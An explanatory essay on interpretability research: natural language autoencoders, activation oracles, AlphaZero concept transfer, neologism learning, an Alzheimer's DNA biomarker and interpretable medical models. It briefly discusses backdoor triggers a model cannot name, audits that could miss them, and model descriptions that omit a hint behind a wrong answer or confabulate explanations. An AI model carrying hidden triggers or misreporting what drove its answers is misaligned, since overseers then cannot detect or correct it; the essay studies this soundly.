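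Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, gives reasons to doubt that the identifying part of a description is accurate, as Šekrst and Geld's argument might suggest it is. When Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, the reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because a similar check found a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction score also held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist. A description can therefore identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor and still be wrong about the particulars and about what the activation does.

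### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

Denamganaï also tested whether the text helps a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a program wrote one true account and eight false ones that differed in one or two claims, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". Another language model then read the autoencoder's description and tried to pick the true account. The gain was calculated as in the study by Mayne and colleagues, but relative to reading a mismatched description. It was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. A gain of 12% would raise a reader's success from 60% to about 65%. When the reader was given the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%.

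A reader who only had to identify which conversation a description came from did much better. The gains for Qwen ranged from 58% to 74%, depending on how the reader used the evidence. This fits Dingeto's finding that the descriptions preserve the gist. A doctor might learn from such a description that a model's internal state concerned chest pain, but not which cause of chest pain the model rated most likely.

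*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), compares descriptions with the text the model had read. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, such claims became more common as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed flat in Claude models. The two teams used different models and different automated judges, so both results may be right. Neither is evidence that better reconstruction alone will make the descriptions more truthful.

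The descriptions were still useful. A language model given only the description chose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also find that the loss fails to reward some informative descriptions. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out two directions, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the blur. If the blurred copy could be either north or east, the description "east or west" identifies it as east, and the loss rewards the verbaliser.

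| Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Anthropic's release | Retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, but well over half of the claims were still unsupported. It too rewards the verbaliser for statements that help recover the activation, even if they are false.

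### Evidence in favour

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the nearest thing to a reply from the original team, since Mossing also co-wrote the first paper. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that was present in the model but not reflected in its direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so such descriptions may add less for a more capable model.

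Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model acted as a judge, rewarding claims it could verify from the text and penalising those it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere, but the descriptions became vague when they used the judge throughout a long training run. The judge also can't check statements about the model's own reasoning, which concern Šekrst and Geld most.

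Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of training. With further training, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the techniques behind mathematical answers, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that the text reflects what is in the activation. They tested the released verbalisers on word analogies. The classic example takes the activation for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", which should give "queen". The verbalisers had never been trained on such combinations, but when they read the result at the position of the word, their descriptions named the expected word between 80% and 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. A verbaliser that ignored the activation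 and wrote something plausible could not do this. The test concerns single words, though, and doesn't show that longer statements about a model's reasoning are accurate.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers make one by training a copy of the original model on examples with known answers. In each example, they add the activation to the copy's internal state at a placeholder in the prompt. In some examples, the original model's conversation began with a hidden instruction, and the oracle has to answer questions about that instruction from an activation alone.

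A doctor might prefer an oracle to an autoencoder because she could ask it directly whether the model had considered a blood clot. But an oracle could be a human simulator, like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described. An autoencoder's main training needs no correct answers and doesn't reward it for agreeing with people, although its initial guesses come from another language model.

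The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked an oracle about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, its answer was an invented story about a memorable brand name. An open description that mentions a blood clot unprompted is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than an oracle's yes to a question about clots.

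In Denamganaï's test with nearly identical accounts, an oracle's answers gave the reader a gain of 19%, so the answers also lost most of the detail. But the oracle received only a general request, and it might have done better with questions about the points where the accounts differed.

### Information that may be "unverbalizable"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot express some of the information in its activations. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model to change its behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They report that this has not hindered their audits so far, but an audit that relied on the descriptions could miss such a case without anyone noticing.

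The FVE helps little here. At 0.7, 30% of the squared error remains, and it could be noise that has no effect on the answer, familiar details that did not fit into the text, or distinctions for which nobody has a word. Even a very high FVE would not answer the question. If the pattern that decides between two diagnoses accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, descriptions could omit it completely and still reach 0.99.

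Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations would reveal that a hint had caused a wrong answer. They marked the correct option in 30 exam questions and a wrong one in the 31st. Performance stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. But in a similar test on two other models, Denamganaï found that a linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the activations, could detect whether a hint had caused the answer. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, even though the activations contained this information.

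The information can still be put into words, since "the hint changed the answer" is an ordinary sentence. The verbaliser may have left it out because it did little to improve the reconstruction. For a concept without a human name, the most efficient description might be a new word that the verbaliser and reconstructor both use consistently, but the penalty that keeps the text readable pushes the verbaliser towards existing words. Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, want people to learn new words for machine concepts.

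### Models that have no language

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model they describe, so they can already process English and they handle information in much the same way as that model. A copy of EchoNext can only turn an ECG into a risk score, and a copy of a network that reads scans or DNA can't produce text either if the network was never trained on it. Researchers would have to connect such a network to a separate language model and train that model to interpret unfamiliar activations. They would probably start with descriptions by cardiologists or geneticists, in which case the initial text would contain only what these experts already notice.

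Nobody seems to have published a complete natural language autoencoder for an image or genome model, but some systems partly translate internal activity into text. *Can neurons speak?* (2026) describes one that works from the activity of a mouse's brain cells while the animal looks at images. A network learns to predict, from the cells' activity, the numbers that an existing vision-language model would compute for the same image. The vision-language model then describes the image from these predicted numbers, without receiving the image itself. The developers never trained the language part on brain data.

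The same approach could connect a medical network to a language model, but with a serious limitation. The bridge learns to reproduce the vision-language model's own representation of the image, so it would lose any information that only the brain cells, or only EchoNext, had detected. The language model has also learned what images usually contain, and could fill gaps in a poor signal with plausible details.

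*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) goes in the opposite direction. An unmodified language model turns a written description of a protein into a list of numbers, and a small trained network adapts these for a program that generates protein structures. This process resembles the reconstructor's half of the round trip. Researchers could join this system to a verbaliser for a protein model and measure reconstruction, but, as with language models, a good score would not show that the description was true.

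## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

Four of the world's strongest chess players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its plans, although nobody could say exactly what the examples had in common. So people can learn something from a network without anyone first putting it into words. It is harder to show that the players learned a concept that was new to them. In other work, some researchers have taught a language model new words and asked it what they mean, and others have traced a blood test for Alzheimer's disease back to a property of DNA that a laboratory can measure.

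### A skill: chess plans from AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, but it learned many of the ideas that human players use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method missed.

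To look for ideas that human players lack, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, made use of the way AlphaZero chooses a move. Its network suggests promising moves, and a search program follows them several moves ahead and settles on one line of play. The researchers compared the activations along this line with those along a line that AlphaZero had considered and rejected. If a concept motivated the choice, it should be more strongly present in the chosen line. They therefore looked for a pattern v that solves this problem:

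minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation after t moves of the rejected line. The dot is the usual test for a concept, which multiplies each number in the concept's pattern by the matching number in the activation and adds up the products. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (3, 1, 4) in the chosen line and (3, 2, 1) in the rejected line. The pattern (0, 0, 1) would separate them, because the total is 4 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected line.

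The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, so the pattern uses only a few of the 16,384 numbers in a layer. A pattern made entirely of zeros would also satisfy the inequalities, so something, such as a minimum margin, has to rule it out. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. A pattern could fit a single comparison by accident, so they added rejected lines that branched off at later moves.

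The researchers concentrated on two layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games did. In one layer, activations covered 7,857 independent directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. The positions themselves were no more varied, since the same count on the raw input was 730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's.

Many patterns found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them. First, they kept only the concepts that another network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that fitted the pattern. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. When they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, it learned the concept more slowly. This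 filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining pattern from the main directions in human games and again from the main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a pattern only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of these patterns, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

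In a puzzle for one of the surviving concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move weakened the position of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better in the resulting position, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

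Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but combining the two for a long-term advantage was unfamiliar. The researchers describe the concept only loosely, as using tactical threats for strategic ends, and concede that it may not be clear what its example positions have in common.

Each grandmaster first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name the concepts or tell the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

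| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Taken together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. (The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives 44% for the fourth player's final score, which would be 7 of 16.)

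The results cover only 13 concepts. The players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the rise very unlikely to be chance, but that figure looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. The true average gain could then be between about 0.2 and 1.5 puzzles. An improvement is still likely, but its size is very uncertain.

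The preprint also discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, but the test can't show that the concept is beyond human understanding. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle and learns nothing from the lesson. With four puzzles before the lesson and four after, the second score will be lower than the first about 36% of the time, and higher equally often. Each grandmaster also studied a different set of concepts, so we can't compare two players' results to tell whether the difficulty lay in the concept or in the person.

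The study also had no control group. The players may have done better because they had practised, because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility but think it less likely in players at this level, who look for unobvious moves anyway. A group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to test these explanations. The experiment with student networks included this comparison, and its results give some reason for caution. Training on a concept's positions also improved the networks' play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so at least part of what they learned was general.

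The grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's move more often in certain kinds of position, but nobody tested whether they could define the concepts they had studied. Even after seeing the solutions, they called some ideas hard to spot. A hospital could try something similar by showing doctors ECGs that share a pattern in EchoNext's activations. Delavari and colleagues took a step in this direction by training ophthalmologists, but they began with features they had already put into words. Doctors would also need feedback from echocardiograms, because if they learned only to agree with EchoNext, they could pick up its shortcuts along with its knowledge.

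### A label: new words for a language model

Schut and colleagues avoided the need for words by teaching with examples. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead tested coining new words, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and gave it its own list of numbers, called an embedding. They copied the starting numbers from an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", then trained only the new embedding and kept all the existing weights fixed.

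Each training example had a question, a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and a reply of the desired kind, such as a single sentence. Each word had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make the desired replies more likely than the model's usual ones. The new word could therefore only trigger behaviour the model was already capable of.

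The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a description of it, although the training examples contained neither. To check an answer, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the replies in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

One synonym for the word trained on single-sentence replies was "lack", which seemed odd. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training replies averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between the usual and desired lengths. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma gave little more than the main ingredients and the instruction to repeat. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never seen the new word. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

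Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has the same effect on a model as the new word but seems unrelated to human readers. It is a small, real example of the danger that Denamganaï's proof describes for natural language autoencoders, in which a text can work well for the machine and still mislead a human reader. But "lack" is not completely mysterious, since a person who received a request containing it might also guess that something should be left out.

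The researchers repeated the test for seven kinds of reply. The percentages show how much each wording closed the gap between the model's usual replies and the training replies.

| Kind of reply | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
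| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well, except the one for long replies. Most of the first synonyms did not work well, and many seem to come from the word each embedding started as. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short replies started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training had changed what these words did, but the meanings the model gave for them still partly reflected their starting points. The flattery word had also started as "single", which could explain its synonym "unrivaled".

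The long descriptions did much better, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could therefore use the style of the answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word "like", which Gemma may simply have used more often in its answers.

A high score also doesn't show that a description is accurate. The training examples for wrong replies scored 7.6 out of 10 for wrongness. The long description called for random words or strings of characters, misspellings and perhaps refusals, which raised the score to about 9.3. The 127% in the table therefore reflects replies that scored higher for wrongness than the training examples. A reader of that description would expect the new word to produce gibberish, but the training examples were chosen only for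 being wrong. Plug-in evaluation shows that two wordings have a similar effect on one measurement, and they could still differ in every other respect.

All seven kinds of reply were ordinary human ideas that the researchers had picked in advance. The experiment that came closest to a machine concept used replies to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference reply. No person could sort replies this way by reading them. Given a new word for this property, Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. About 63% of the replies were also short, so brevity may be part of the word's meaning for the model, but no one has yet described the rest.

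People who use this word can't define the concept it labels. The word is useful for giving instructions because it reliably changes what the model does, but a doctor would want to use it to understand what a model has detected in a patient. Training a new word also requires examples of the concept, which someone must first find by measuring a property, as with the Gemini probabilities, or by searching the activations, as with AlphaZero.

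### A hypothesis: DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, known as cell-free DNA. Prima Mente, a biology company, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stood for either one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

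The classifier worked well, but Prima Mente didn't know which signals it used, so it asked Goodfire, an interpretability company, to find out. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the investigation. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the team expected methylation to be the main signal.

They first trained probes on the activations. The probes recovered a DNA fragment's methylation and length, but did less well on which part of the genome it came from. As with race in the X-ray networks, this showed that the activations contained the information, but not that the classifier used it.

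To find out what the classifier relied on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each of the autoencoder's features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

Fragment length has a known biological basis. Cells wrap their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes, and when a cell dies, enzymes cut the DNA mostly between the spools. A typical fragment is therefore about 167 base pairs long, with 147 wrapped around the spool and the rest linking it to the next one. When Goodfire plotted the activations by fragment length, the points formed a U-shaped curve that bent differently around 147 and 167 base pairs, as if Pleiades represented those lengths with special precision.

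The team then tried to predict the disease without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They drew 100 random samples from the training patients, in which the same patient could appear more than once, and kept the 11 features that the selection procedure picked in at least 90 of the samples. They then predicted the disease from these 11 with a logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability.

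Goodfire tested it on 25 people from another group, called OPTIMA, and built comparison models in the same way from other kinds of feature.

| Features | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length alone appears to have some predictive value, but the first interval runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease, moving one patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.08. Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the markers in earlier research. The scores fit that conclusion, but the intervals overlap so much that results from a larger group could reverse the order.

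The "independent cohort" was also only partly independent. OPTIMA stands for the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both groups came from the same area. They differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, which makes the test harder than one on patients from the original study, but still much easier than one in another country with different laboratories.

Fragment length could be a shortcut, which Goodfire lists among the limitations. If staff leave a blood sample standing before they process it, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. If a memory clinic usually processed its patients' blood later than a research centre processed the volunteers', fragment length would separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to the brain. Goodfire ranked each measure across the regions within each person, which would remove a change that affected all regions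 equally but not one that affected some regions more than others.

The final classifier did no better than chance on patients with Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease rather than common to all diseases that damage the brain. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't exclude a shortcut. If the classifier relied on a difference in how staff handled samples in the Alzheimer's studies, it would also fail in a Parkinson's study that handled all samples the same way.

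The 11-feature model also doesn't show how much of Pleiades' performance comes from fragment length. The retinal study had the same gap, since its five measurable features predicted sex but may not have been the ones the network used. Goodfire has better evidence on this point than Delavari and colleagues had, because it traced the classifier's features before building the simple model. But it identified those features by what they correlated with, and a feature that correlates with length could also track something else that varies with length.

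Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to look for tumours, but nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's disease. The model supplied a new connection between known things, and the researchers could state it in a sentence that other laboratories can test. So the case is weak evidence that networks hold concepts that humans lack, but better evidence that looking inside a network can help scientists choose which of thousands of possible signals to examine first, which is the benefit Goodfire emphasises.

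### Has anyone confirmed the Alzheimer's result?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have confirmed that fragment length detects Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page aimed at customers, describes the markers as undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Pleiades beats other DNA models at tasks such as finding the elements that regulate genes. Those results support the model's general quality but don't show whether fragment length detects the disease.

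Prima Mente has made stronger claims for the full system. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, which rose to 97% when the company added protein markers such as p-tau217. These figures don't apply to the 11-feature model, and they are hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

Protein tests for Alzheimer's already set a high standard, so a test based on DNA fragments would have to add something, for example by finding patients whom the protein tests miss. According to the Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026), the FDA had cleared four blood tests for the disease by September 2026, the first in May 2025. That one measures the ratio of the protein p-tau217 to a form of amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease.

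A British study called SANDBOX may eventually provide some of the evidence. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* describes a trial of a new assessment for people referred to memory clinics. The assessment combines p-tau217, epigenetic markers (which include methylation), digital memory tests and an AI risk score. GEN reported that Pleiades was already in use at 15 sites. At least one site was still being set up when NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page listed the site's start date as September 2026.

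SANDBOX won't be an independent check, because its chief investigator, Ivan Koychev, is also Prima Mente's head of clinical translation, according to a MediWales notice. And if the combined assessment works, p-tau217 could be mostly responsible. To test Goodfire's hypothesis, the researchers would have to report how well fragment length alone predicts the disease and how much it adds to the p-tau217 test. Ideally, a separate team would process all the samples in the same way without knowing who had the disease.

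### Protein features without a name

Elana Simon and James Zou also used sparse autoencoders to study a protein model, ESM-2, in *InterPLM* (2024), which did not involve Goodfire or Prima Mente. ESM-2 learned about proteins by predicting missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein's chain. Simon and Zou compared the features they found with biologists' annotations, which mark things like where a protein binds to another molecule.

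In a single layer of ESM-2, up to 2,548 features were interpretable, and they matched up to 143 known biological concepts. At most 46 of the original neurons in a layer clearly matched a concept, and they covered only 15 concepts. Most of the known biology found in ESM-2 was therefore spread across many neurons, and looking only at single neurons would have missed it.

Other features responded to consistent patterns but matched no existing annotation. These may be concepts that only the machine has, or biologists may simply not have recorded something they would easily recognise. Simon and Zou had a language model propose descriptions for such features. This produces hypotheses quickly, but the descriptions may only reflect what people expect.

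The researchers also used features with a known meaning to suggest annotations that were missing from protein databases. If a feature responds to a certain binding site in hundreds of proteins, and responds the same way to a protein with no such site on record, that protein may have the site too. A biologist can test the protein for it, even if the feature's label is only roughly right.

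## Can a model be built from terms that people already understand?

A model can usually be built from familiar terms when the data are patient records, such as ages, blood pressures and test results. A model of this kind that doctors can read is often about as accurate as an unreadable one. This is harder with images, where restricting a model to named findings can make it much less accurate. Some models that appear to use only such findings also pass other information along with them.

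### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known argument for interpretable models. If a post-hoc explanation described a model perfectly, she argues, it would compute the same thing as the model, and a hospital could use it instead. Any other explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the reader doesn't know which ones. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

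An explanation can match a model's answers and still misdescribe its calculation, as Claude's account of its addition did. In Rudin's example, a program predicts new arrests from age and criminal record alone. A rule based on race could match most of its predictions, because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data.

Rudin therefore wants developers to build interpretable models from the start for decisions with serious consequences. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs. But Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The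 comparison is therefore weak evidence that simple rules can match a large neural network.

She also argues more generally that very different models often perform almost equally well on the same data. She calls the models that perform nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

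Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets, meaning large sets of models that perform about equally well, to chance in the outcomes. For example, whether a patient survives pneumonia depends partly on events that nobody recorded. A very flexible model fits some of this chance in its training data and then does worse on new patients, so developers choose from simpler models. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that models that are simpler still are then likely to perform nearly as well.

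This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset. Rudin also limits the argument by accepting that very complex networks dominate tasks where chance plays no part in the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Medicine has tasks of this kind, such as detecting a fracture on an X-ray, but it also has tasks that involve chance, such as predicting whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years.

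### One curve for each variable

A generalised additive model (GAM) is one of the main interpretable designs for tables. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it has the form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, β₀ is a starting score, and x₁ to xₖ are the patient's measurements. Each f is a curve that training fits to the data. To read the model, a doctor finds the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds up the heights. In logistic regression, an older method, every f is a straight line, so the risk can't stay flat until a certain age and then rise.

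In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used such a model to predict deaths among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. A starting score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The curve for age stays at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. If all the other curves are at zero, the risk is about 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which would raise the older patient's risk to about 30% or more.

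The curves can also reveal problems in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of the patients had a recorded rate of zero. Zero turned out to mean a normal or missing measurement, and the data contained no rates between 40 and 120.

A plain GAM can't represent findings that matter only in combination. In the first model in the earlier SHAP table, neither finding raised the risk alone, but together they raised it from 10% to 70%. A GAM could reproduce this only with an extra term that adds about 3 points for patients with both findings. Caruana and colleagues added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs to their model and displayed each as a coloured grid.

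A model can be hard to understand even when every part of it can be plotted. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by their effect on the individual patient, and say that often fewer than 100 are relevant. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the grids in current models can be too irregular to check against medical knowledge. His model allows only a simple bell shape for each pair. On six datasets it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pairs.

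### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. Its most accurate models were neural networks. Another program produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If doctors had used the prediction of low risk to keep them at home, these patients would have lost the treatment that had protected them.

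The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where asthma had a single weight they could change.

Twenty years later, the GAM built by Caruana and colleagues learned the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspect this is likewise because these patients get earlier and more intensive care. A doctor can delete or redraw the curves behind these patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the original neural network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not found it.

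Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so a model that rated asthma as protective would probably have scored slightly better than a corrected one.

To recognize the error in a readable model, somebody has to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If doctors don't know how a variable should affect risk, they may mistake a misleading curve for a discovery. Deleting a variable and retraining the model may not fix the error either, because related variables can pick up the deleted variable's effect. For example, wheezing was another of the 46 inputs, and its curve could have absorbed part of the asthma effect.

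### From named findings to a diagnosis

A GAM is of little use for images because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. A concept bottleneck model instead uses a network to convert the image into a list of named findings that doctors already understand. A second, usually simple model then calculates the diagnosis from that list alone.

Suppose the second model estimates the risk that a nodule in the lung is cancer:

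log-odds = −2 + 2.5 × (spiky edge) + 2 × (growth since last scan) − 3 × (calcified throughout)

Each finding is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network marks the spiky edge as present and the other two findings as absent, which gives a score of 0.5 and a risk of 62%. The radiologist sees that the nodule is smooth and that the "spikes" are blood vessels passing behind it. Unlike a heat map, this model lets her correct the error. When she changes the finding to 0, the score falls to −2 and the risk to 12%.

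*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the effect of correcting a model's findings on knee X-rays. Replacing two of the predicted findings with the true ones reduced the typical error in the predicted severity of arthritis from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program writes a caption for a photograph and then classifies the caption. Adding one suitable concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the hardest classes. However, the researchers chose the concept by looking up the correct answer, which a doctor can't do.

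Corrections can also carry through a series of calculations. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses whether a brain tumour is responding to treatment. If it measures growth from 20 to 30 millilitres, it calculates a 50% increase. When a doctor corrects the second volume to 22, the model recalculates the increase as 10% and updates the criteria that depend on it.

The network needs training images with labelled findings, which are expensive to get from radiologists, as *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) notes. Radiologists also disagree about findings, so the labels are often noisy or incomplete, according to *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026).

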